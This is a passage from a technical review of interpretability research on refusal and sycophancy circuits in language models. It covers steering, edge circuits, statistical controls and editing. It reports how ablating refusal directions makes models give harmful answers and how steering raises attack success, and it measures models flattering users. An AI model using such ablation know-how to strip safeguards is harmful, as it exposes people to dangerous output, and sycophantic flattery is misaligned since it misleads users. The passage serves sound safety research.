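The selected edges carry nearly the whole effect of steering, which fails without them. However, this result applies only to the steered model. To study ordinary refusal, the team combined the 699 reconstruction edges with a different set of 10,000 downstream edges, found by comparing normal runs with runs that lacked the direction. With only these 10,699 edges intact, the model refused 58 of 64 harmful prompts, compared with 63 normally and 20 with the direction removed. With the same number of edges chosen by a direct search from input to output, it refused only 33. A connected circuit from the direct search needed 21,605 edges to reach similar faithfulness.

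The direction is therefore a useful place to divide the refusal computation. This doesn't show that the coordinate is the only information passed from the upstream part to the downstream part, because the joined circuit passes on the entire layer-15 state. Counting the edges shared by the two downstream sets would test more directly whether steering and ordinary refusal use the same route.

### Sycophancy: easy to steer, harder to explain

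Steering against sycophancy was just as easy to trace. The team took a direction from the model's answers at layer 20 and found 2,998 edges that transmit it. A judge scored sycophancy from 0 to 100. Full steering lowered the score from 80.2 to 38.7. Steering through only the selected edges gave a score of 39.4, while steering through random edges gave 79.7.

In the reconstruction tests, however, the largest connected circuit tested for the answer direction had 14,656 edges and reached only 77% faithfulness. A second direction, taken from the end of the prompt, needed 16,451 edges to exceed 85%. The two directions complement each other. On 300 questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and normal behaviour, steering with the answer direction closed 21.0%, and steering with both closed 74.9%.

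The most informative test uses the natural difference between two runs of the same question, one with an instruction to flatter and one with the opposite instruction. The team replaced parts of the flattering run's layer-20 state with values from the other run, then measured the preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one.

| Part of the state replaced | Share of the natural effect removed |
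|---|---|
| The coordinate only | 29.7% |
| Everything except the coordinate | 48.5% |
| The whole state | 80.8% |

Each row is a separate intervention, so the first two percentages are not shares of a single total. Even replacing the whole state accounts for less than 100% of the effect, probably because the replacement covers only the answer's tokens and later layers can still attend to the flattering instruction in the prompt. The coordinate has a real effect, but it accounts for less than half of the instruction's effect.

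A circuit built from the two instructions, without any steering, confirms that the natural computation is broad. Removing 9,776 edges cut sycophancy from 82.0 to 20.4, but keeping only those edges gave a score of just 27.4. Preserving most of the behaviour required 99,979 edges, which gave a score of 75.1 against a normal 80.5. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found that steering attention heads worked better than steering the residual stream, which is consistent with a single residual direction being incomplete.

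The 94.2% for refusal and the 29.7% for sycophancy don't measure the same thing. The refusal test damages edges chosen because they build the coordinate, so much of the damage is bound to pass through it. The sycophancy test changes everything that the instruction changes. A matching test for refusal would give a harmful prompt the coordinate of its harmless partner and measure how much of the difference disappears. The edge counts also come from different corruptions. The results support a difference between the two behaviours but not its apparent size.

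Other limits apply to both. The study covers one model, and EAP-IG returns only one high-scoring set of edges when there may be many. Instructions induce the sycophancy, and a single model judges it. The large natural circuit has no random circuit of equal size as a control. The team tested how the smaller connected reconstruction circuits affect behaviour on only eight questions.

### Which components assemble the refusal direction

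Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied the first half of the circuit in four models using larger units, whole attention and MLP layers. They removed the direction from the outputs of selected components before those outputs joined the residual stream, rather than from the stream itself. To choose the components, they started with every one before the steering layer and discarded the least useful, one at a time, until the loss in effect became too large.

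The measure is the share of 512 held-out harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. The third column compares the selected set with removing the direction from the stream at one layer. The last column gives the rate of harmful answers when the direction is removed from only the discarded components.

| Model | Share of components selected | Effect retained | Discarded components only |
|---|---|---|---|
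| Gemma-2-2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The discarded components have a weak effect in Gemma and Phi, even though they outnumber the selected ones in every model. In Mistral and especially Qwen, a good deal of the signal also runs through the rest of the network. Reporting only the effect retained by the selected components would make Qwen look like one of the most localised of the four models.

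In all four models, the initial set was so redundant that removing any single component changed almost nothing. Individual components became important only after the others had been removed. Several removals often tied for the smallest loss. When the team broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of a model's set, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some versions. The versions performed almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for the shared components than for any exact list.

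The selected components' direct writes add up to only 50% to 63% of the direction. Refusal can apparently fail while part of the signal remains, as expected if it depends on a threshold. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions, and several wrote along the direction mainly on harmful prompts, while MLP layers tended to write along it on both harmful and harmless prompts. Weng and colleagues found a larger total contribution from MLPs, but they measured the whole network, whereas Siu and colleagues measured only up to the steering layer.

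These percentages are much larger than the 0.27% of edges in the reconstruction circuit. Much of the gap comes from counting components instead of edges, since one attention layer has many incoming and outgoing edges and only a few of them may matter. The experiments also differ in purpose, since Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu look for edges that can rebuild a value, while Siu and colleagues look for components that must all lose the direction before refusal fails.

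### How steering reaches the output

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha studied the second half of the path by tracing refusal steering through whole answers in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. About 10%, 11% and 8% of the edges after the steering point, respectively, recovered 85% of steering's effect on next-token preferences, and the remaining edges recovered almost nothing.

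They then compared three ways of finding a steering vector in the Gemma and Llama models: the difference in means, training on example answers, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The vectors point in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more when comparing a smaller circuit with a larger one, and each vector worked well through the circuits found for the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. This helps to explain why *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that control safety refusals about equally well. Different vectors can act through the same later parts of the model, so a vector that steers refusal well is not necessarily the model's own refusal signal.

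Cheng and colleagues separated steering's effect on the weights an attention head gives to tokens from its effect on the content the head copies from them. They ran the unsteered model at every step, stored its attention weights, and forced the steered model to use them. In another condition, they froze the copied content instead. They also subtracted the steering vector just before it entered the heads' copying step or the MLPs, which blocks only the vector's direct effect on those components.

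| What the team blocked | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given unsafe answers | Average loss of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97–100% | 80–85% | – |
| Changes in attention weights | 86–97% | 70–74% | 8.8% |
| Changes in copied content | 1–51% | 6–33% | 64.0% |
| Direct effect on copied content | 11–81% | 20–47% | 47.0% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 38–71% | 9–57% | 45.2% |

The ranges cover the three models. The middle columns show steering towards and away from refusal, and a lower figure in either means that less of the steering survived.

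Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that a head at token $i$ gives to token $j$, let $h_j$ be the state at token $j$, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. Steering adds the same vector $\alpha s$ at every token. Leaving aside the rescaling step, the head's output becomes:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(h_j + \alpha s)W = \sum_j A_{ij}h_jW + \alpha\, sW$$

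The attention weights add up to 1, so the head writes $\alpha sW$ regardless of which tokens it attends to. For one Gemma head, projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary gave words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition", even where projecting the steering vector itself gave no interpretable words.

Ordinary refusals seem to depend more than steered ones on what attention heads attend to. Frank's candidate gate in Qwen3-8B attends to the sensitive word, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku a harm signal disrupted attention to the right answer. Steering at every token supplies a signal that attention would otherwise have to collect from particular words. Steering may therefore join the natural computation partway through and skip the step that gathers evidence of harm, but no experiment has compared steered and ordinary refusals in the same model.

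Steering at every step is also a different intervention from steering once. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction to a multilingual model in a single pass, and the direction's effect on refusal words faded within about two layers. Adding it again for each new token recovered 65% of the refusal effect. Both transmission studies steer repeatedly, so their circuits describe the effect of sustained steering. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, with one steering layer per model, and left the role of the MLPs largely unexplored.

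### Directions and component circuits compared

| | Direction | Component circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: averages from a few hundred prompts and a sweep over layers | High: gradient screens, exact checks or repeated generation |
| Coverage | Acts on the signal whichever component wrote it | Acts only on listed parts and can miss backups |
| Side effects | Often small, but severe in some models | Can be smaller, if the parts are specific to the behaviour |
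| What it explains | That a signal controls the behaviour | Which parts write the signal and which respond to it |

Finding a direction clearly takes less computing time than finding a circuit. The circuit search by Siu and colleagues needed 354 to 446 rounds of generated answers per model and took 8 to 23 hours, and it started from a direction they already had.

Neither a direction nor a component circuit clearly covers more of the model's refusal behavior. A direction includes contributions from components that no search has found, which matters in a model as redundant as Qwen3-4B. But it covers only the kinds of refusal included in the averages used to compute it, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which the same vector had a strong effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Beyond a Single Direction*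 (2026) found that in reasoning models, the written chain of thought partly counteracted steering unless the model could rewrite it. A component circuit is similarly limited by the prompts used to find it. Either kind of edit needs separate tests to show what refusal behavior remains.

The side effects of the two edits differed most in Phi-4-mini. Removing the direction from every earlier component lowered its general knowledge score by 22.4 points and its school mathematics score by 28.1, while the selective edit lowered them by 2.0 and 1.4. The selective edit also changed only about half of the residual stream's numbers, so the choice of components may not fully explain the smaller losses. In the other three models, neither edit lowered either score by more than 3 points, and the selective edit did slightly worse on mathematics in Gemma and Mistral. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*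 (2024) reports that directional ablation made one model produce nonsense.

Steering vectors meant for other purposes can also weaken safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reduced this effect by removing the part of each vector that overlaps with the refusal direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that this remedy helped consistently but modestly, and that using a direction learned specifically for the purpose worked much better. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original vectors raised the success rate of one attack by 47.7 points. After correction with the learned direction, no attack's success rate was more than 4.2 points above the baseline. The standard refusal direction captures only a little of what those vectors disturb.

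Studying directions can also show what content affects a model's behaviour, which a list of components does not. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, patched progressively larger portions of OLMo-3's moral representations between matched requests. Larger patches changed the model's moral judgements more, but they changed its refusals no more than patching a single harm direction did. Results from three other models were less uniform.

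The two methods work best together. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* estimated refusal directions both from the full residual stream and from the output of the component that writes the signal. Strengthening the direction estimated from the stream made the text degenerate at most of the strengths tested, while strengthening the one estimated from the component improved refusal. Applying the same direction to the stream or to the component's output produced no detectable difference in results, so knowing the component helped in estimating the direction but not in choosing where to apply it.

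## Controls that a claim of localisation must pass

If a model refuses less often after an intervention, that does not prove the researcher has found the part responsible for refusal. Removing any large part of a network can disturb its answers, and when researchers test many candidates, the top-scoring one can look important by chance. The table lists six common errors and a control for each.

| Possible error | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
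|---|---|---|
| Any damage of this size would do the same | The same intervention on random parts, equal in number and depth | Random parts have a similar effect |
| Any direction that separates two sets of prompts would do the same | A direction fitted to an irrelevant contrast | It changes refusal about as much |
| The circuit is incomplete | Removing the circuit and keeping its complement, the rest of the model | The behaviour survives |
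| The result holds only for the prompts used in the search | New questions, wordings and categories | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| The best candidate won by luck | The best score from shuffled data | It is just as high |
| The interval is too narrow | Resampling whole questions | The wider interval includes zero |

### Random parts and irrelevant directions

A random set drawn from the whole network may fall mostly in layers that matter little, so a selected set that beats it may show only that the search found the right layers. Eswar and colleagues avoided this by drawing their random rows from the same layers as the selected ones. The control can also narrow a claim, as it did for Weng and colleagues in Gemma, where random later MLP layers blocked nearly as much of the signal as the selected ones. Frank's human-labelled test had no such control, so it does not rule out that disabling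 any ten heads would have weakened refusal too.

The comparison needs more than one random set, because a selected set that is no better than random will still beat all of three random sets one time in four, and all of 19 one time in 20.

A random vector is too weak a control for a claim about a direction. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.017 with any given direction, and removing the random direction changes almost nothing the model uses. A fairer control is a direction fitted by the same procedure to a contrast that should not matter. In Foo and Lee's audio study, a direction between two sets of harmless prompts could have as large an effect as the harm direction from more natural prompts.

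### The rest of the model

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe four ways to test a circuit. Applied to refusal, they look like this:

| Prompt | Parts that take their values from the other prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The circuit | Refusal disappears |
| Harmless | The circuit | Refusal appears |
| Harmful | Everything else | Refusal remains |
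| Harmless | Everything else | No refusal |

The first and third tests can give different results. In the toy model where either head is enough, a "circuit" that contains only head A passes the third test because A alone sustains refusal, but it fails the first because B takes over when A's contribution is removed. A study that reports only how well the circuit works on its own would miss B. Siu and colleagues ran a version of the third test by editing only the discarded components, and their circuit for Qwen3-4B partly failed it.

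### New wordings

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, studied models that answer a factual question correctly and then face an objection from the user. A model capitulates, or *flips*, if it switches to a wrong answer. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 568 trivia questions. They used four kinds of objection, such as simple doubt or an emotional appeal, with five wordings of each.

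The extra wordings overturned one of the team's own findings. Using a single sentence for each kind of objection, the team had found that emotional objections swayed Llama-3.2-1B far more than simple doubt did, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five wordings, the ratio was 0.86, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The earlier result depended on the particular sentences used, so testing the same sentences on new questions would not have exposed the error.

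### The best of 1,000 inert heads

Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads and none of them affects refusal. A researcher patches each head on 100 pairs of prompts. The measured effect on a single pair varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 5% of the gap between the harmful and harmless runs. The average over 100 pairs then has a standard error of 5%/√100, or 0.5%.

The highest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed values lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean:

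$$0 + 3.24 \times 0.5\% \approx 1.6\%$$

The best head therefore appears to have a necessity of 1.6%, similar to many single-head effects in real studies. If it were the only candidate tested, its p-value would be about 0.0006. About 50 of the inert heads would pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level.

A valid threshold is one that the best inert head exceeds only 5% of the time. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution:

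$$\Phi(t)^{1000} = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 3.88$$

This corresponds to an effect of 1.94%, so the top candidate, at 1.6%, fails. It would also fail a retest on 100 new pairs, where its expected effect is zero.

Researchers can estimate the threshold for a head's score from the data, since the scores of real heads are neither independent nor normally distributed. They randomly swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless" within pairs, recompute the score of every head and keep only the highest. After a few hundred repeats, the 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold. The procedure has to cover every candidate the researchers tried, including alternative layers, token positions and scoring methods.

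Aamir and Bin Adil used this correction when they looked for heads that distinguish flips from *holds*, where the model keeps its correct answer. They scored heads by AUROC, the probability that a random flip ranks above a random hold, so 0.5 is chance. In the smallest Qwen model, the best of 336 heads scored 0.742, above the 0.70 they required for a usable signal, but the threshold from shuffled labels was also 0.742.

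### Questions, not answers

A study can generate many answers to each question, but these are not independent pieces of evidence. If the $m$ answers to one question have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 150 questions, four answers each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the variance of the estimate is 2.5 times what it would be if all the answers were independent. The 600 answers then carry as much information as 240 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is about 1.6 times as wide as one that treats every answer as separate. If the model always responds the same way to a given question, the 600 answers count as only 150.

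The usual remedy is to resample whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each, and recompute the effect. The spread of the effect over many repeats gives its confidence interval.

This interval does not account for variation between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) in the first run but complied with them in the second. Researchers can measure this variation only by repeating the whole experiment.

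### Ablating a rejected direction

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents capitulation. They took the difference in mean activations between flips and holds on the same question, so that its content would cancel out. Before collecting data, they decided to accept a direction only if it reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit and beat a threshold from shuffled labels. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. It scored 1.000 in all eight models, so the method can find a direction when there is one.

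Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed. The team then ablated the direction in three models and counted flips on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Shuffled threshold | Verdict | Change in flip rate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | Rejected | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | Accepted | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
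| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | Accepted | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. The negative control was ablating the rejected direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If this had also reduced flips, the effect in Qwen2.5-7B might have been a general result of disturbing the network. The team interprets the control as showing no effect, but its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B remains possible. Ablating an irrelevant direction in Qwen2.5-7B would be a closer control because it would use the same model.

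The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a reduction of that size. A direction can therefore predict flips, pass a test fixed in advance and still have little causal effect. The team suggests that directions need to pass the test by a wide margin to have much causal effect, but the evidence for this comes from three models.

Heads in the first layer provided another check, because they have done too little processing to represent whether the model is about to give in. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of them separated flips from holds better than their own shuffled thresholds. This happened because each question received each kind of objection only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. Part of the signal therefore reflects the objection's wording. Wording is unlikely to explain all of it, since directions computed within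 each kind of objection were still positively related, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.50.

The study also measured five hazards that a finished table of results would hide.

| Hazard | What happened | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 10–12% of labels changed | Use one precision throughout and report it |
| Counting withdrawn answers as flips | A comparison in Qwen2.5-1.5B reversed, from an odds ratio of 0.41 to 1.47 | Count the two outcomes separately |
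| Wordings that don't ask the model to reconsider | Apparent withdrawals rose from 0.9% to 25–30%, mostly because models responded to the framing, for example by saying they have no friends | Check what the answers contain |
| Software that allows interventions | Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in repetition in 13% of answers, against under 1% in ordinary software | Generate both conditions with the same software |
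| Thresholds that assume a normal distribution | Qwen2.5-7B's best head, at 0.840, beat the corrected threshold of 0.821 but failed its own threshold of 0.924 | Use percentiles of the shuffled maxima |

The first hazard alone changed a larger share of labels than the ablation did in Qwen2.5-7B, though errors that affect both conditions equally would partly cancel.

### Self-repair

Knocking out an important component can make it look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues called this the *Hydra effect* in 2023, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites it as a source of false negatives in patching.

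In the toy model where B backs up A, patching A lowers the refusal score by only 3, although A was contributing 10. A researcher can measure the compensation by repeating the patch while holding B at its output from the intact run. The score then falls by the full 10.

Holding later components fixed blocks any effect that normally passes through them. A gate that only activates later heads would have no effect in this test, even if refusal depended on it. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect both with later components fixed and with them free to change, along with the change in each later component's contribution, which Frank recorded.

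Self-repair differs from plain redundancy, in which other components already contribute enough and do not need to change. Nguyen and colleagues steered one attention head in a fine-tuned Gemma model and saw little improvement in safety. They attribute this to self-repair, also called the Hydra effect, because all the components they tested had similar effects on refusal, but plain redundancy would explain those similar effects just as well. Measuring how the other components respond to the steering would distinguish the two.

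### The dispute over dormant pathways

Patching along a direction can activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it returns $x$.

Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Replacing the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, even though the third number, which normally carries the signal, has not changed.

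One proposed test splits a direction into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the matrix's output, then patches along the second part alone. If the model really uses the direction, most of the patching effect should remain. The test was tried in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
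|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of one MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the next weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the next weights read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, but the residual-stream direction kept its effect. The researchers conclude that the MLP direction activates a dormant pathway and that the residual-stream direction is a variable the model uses.

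Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. In their view, a search that yields a direction changing 4.2% of answers has failed to find any structure. They also object that Makelov and colleagues, in a second experiment on factual recall, trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not work for any other pair. Makelov and colleagues defend the small effect by arguing that several components can share a signal, so a component that shifts the odds substantially matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

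The reply's main technical argument is that the test rejects even the toy network's correct direction, the third hidden number. The part of that direction that affects the output produces only 20% of the effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation leaves the part at its shortened length, while the formula for patching along a direction requires a length of 1. Rescaling the part to length 1 gives an output of 5. The dormant direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. The reply is therefore right that the test can be uninformative, but the toy example does not show that the test wrongly rejects good directions.

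Both sides found the relevant information in the residual stream and almost none of it in the MLP layer. Their disagreement matters most to people who train directions inside MLP layers. Refusal directions usually come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

### Circuits that change with the method

The original study of this naming task in GPT-2 small reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit with small changes to the method. They replaced connections instead of whole heads, used values from another prompt instead of averages, or intervened at every token instead of selected ones. Depending on the combination of changes, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

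Part of the variation arises because the methods measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network built from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary when its value is patched from another prompt, but essential when it is set to zero, which destroys the information. Three search algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers compared their results with the correct circuit for the replacement method used. In studies of refusal, setting components to zero may likewise identify parts the model needs to write any answer at all. Researchers who make a claim about a circuit therefore have to state which replacement values they used, and ideally repeat the test with another kind.

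### Circuits that change with the prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested how much circuits depend on the prompts used to find them. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They also found separate circuits for different templates on two other tasks and in a second small model.

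A model can use different circuits for different sentence templates, so an intervention can fail on new wording. In one case, patching a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs instead. Models trained to have few non-zero weights have smaller circuits, but they still used different circuits for different templates.

Drawing a new sample of prompts from the same templates also changes the circuit, partly because of how EAP-IG estimates effects. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, even if the activation changes only near the end of the path between the two prompts. The team's alternative, CEAP, pairs each gradient with the change that happens at that step:

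$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Here $x^0,\dots,x^K$ are the blended inputs and $a^k$ is the activation at each. Suppose the activation stays at 0 for four steps and rises to 5 in the fifth, while the gradients are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 5 × 2.6 = 13. CEAP gives 5, because the activation changed only when the gradient was 1. Across the team's tests, circuits from CEAP overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

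*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that in GPT-2 small a component's importance varies between inputs even with exact interventions, so better estimates cannot remove all the instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the dataset changes.

Some apparent failures are harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes extreme when the full model's effect is near zero, as necessity does on a pair with almost no gap. Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute most extreme scores on single prompts to this small denominator.

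These experiments used small, old models and simple tasks, so they do not show how much refusal circuits vary. Refusal circuits may well vary, because harmful requests are far more diverse than these templates, and two ranking methods have already found largely different sets of rows, either of which can install refusal. Researchers can search for circuits separately for each template or category of harm, repeat the search on resampled prompts, and limit their claims to components that keep appearing.

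### Causal scrubbing and the MIB benchmark

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a claim about what a component represents as well as whether the component matters. Suppose the claim is that a head represents only whether a request is harmful. Its output on a harmful request about malware should then be interchangeable with its output on a harmful request about explosives. The researcher makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and checks whether the model still refuses as before. If refusal weakens, the head carries other information that refusal depends on.

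The full version treats every path through the network separately, which Miller and colleagues note is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Even counting each attention and MLP layer as one component, a 36-layer model has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, paths from input to output.

*MIB* instead compares search methods under the same conditions, with fixed pairs of prompts and a private test set. For the naming task, that set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data. One of its scores measures how far a circuit's faithfulness $f$ is from 1, averaged over circuits that contain different shares $k$ of the model's edges:

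$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A perfect score is 0. A method whose circuits reproduce nothing until they include the whole model scores about 0.75, because the benchmark tests no sizes between half the edges and all of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on the benchmark, and the table gives those for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows results for a new method that drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples.

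| Task | Random | EAP | EAP-IG | Stable edges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | – |
| Science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |

All the methods find good circuits for the naming and arithmetic tasks. On the harder tasks, plain EAP matched or outperformed the more elaborate methods, so success on the naming task does not show which method to use on other tasks. In a separate track, *MIB* found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons at isolating a given concept.

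The benchmark also includes a model with a known circuit, where a score of 1 means a method ranks every true edge above every false one. EAP scored 0.78 with average replacement values and 0.73 with values from a matched prompt. In GPT-2 small, the matched-prompt version reproduced behaviour much better, with a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour well without containing the right edges. None of the tasks involves refusal or sycophancy, so the benchmark offers only indirect evidence about methods for finding safety circuits.

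### Different training, different circuits

A circuit may pass all these controls in one model but be absent from another version of that model. Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence from nine models they trained to refuse. The table shows the strongest components they found by exact patching. Components with positive numbers promote refusal, and those with negative numbers oppose it.

| Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on reasoning | ORPO |
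|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP 39 (−0.44) | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs | MLP 31 (−0.36) | MLP 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, the most important component changes from a head that opposes refusal to an MLP that promotes it. In Qwen, MLPs dominate under all three methods, but the strongest MLP opposes refusal after training on reasoning. A map from one version would therefore mislead someone who used it to edit another.

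The broad patterns are more reliable than the exact rankings. When the team resampled the prompts, the rankings for Gemma had an average correlation of 0.93 after training on reasoning, but only 0.45 after plain fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. Low correlations are expected where all components have similar effects, but they mean a difference between two rankings could be noise. The team also used the same random seed throughout, so we do not know how much the circuit varies between runs of the same training method. A more direct test would take the components found in one version of the model, knock them out in each of the other versions, and compare how much refusal drops.

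## Editing located components to strengthen safe behaviour

A component that passes these controls is an obvious candidate for an edit. Developers can make the edit permanent by scaling up the component's output weights by a fixed factor, so that it writes more strongly to the residual stream, or by training the model further and updating only the selected parameters. Both approaches rely on the assumption that the place where researchers locate a behaviour is also a good place to change it.

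### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The best-known test of this assumption, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a very old model with 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed to recalling a fact with causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' method of restoring clean activations in a noisy run. They then edited the same fact at the same layer with ROME, which slightly changes one MLP layer's weights to make the model give a chosen false answer.

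At layer 6, where researchers usually make these edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Part of the reason is that there was little variation to predict, since ROME's edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last.

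Hase and colleagues suggest that a model accumulates information about a fact over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry the fact in normal use, but an edit can work wherever a new signal can override them. They also tested variants of the editing task, including erasing and amplifying facts, with four editing methods. Tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

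In later work, how closely causal tracing results match edit success varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing results correlated strongly with edit success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a wider range of layers than tracing highlighted.

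A successful edit is also only weak evidence that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, another old model, using probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Steering these heads with a standard method worked far better than steering random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to matching the results of training the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. The selected heads' original advantage came from a steering method that suited them, so a fair random control needs an edit optimised for the random heads too. Wang and Veitch chose their heads with probes rather than patching, so causally located heads might still do better.

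Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, used patching, copying activations from a fine-tuned Pythia-410M into its base version. Patching five of the 408 components recovered 93% of the fine-tuning gain on general-knowledge questions and all of it on biomedical ones, but only 34% on school mathematics. Asiaee then trained small adapters, which add a trainable update to frozen weights, in the base model. With equal numbers of parameters, adapters in the located blocks did about as well as adapters in random blocks on general-knowledge and biomedical questions, and slightly worse on mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because Asiaee chose the blocks by their attention heads, although most of the top components were MLPs. The gain was also partly superficial, since 89% of it on general knowledge came from the token that ends the answer.

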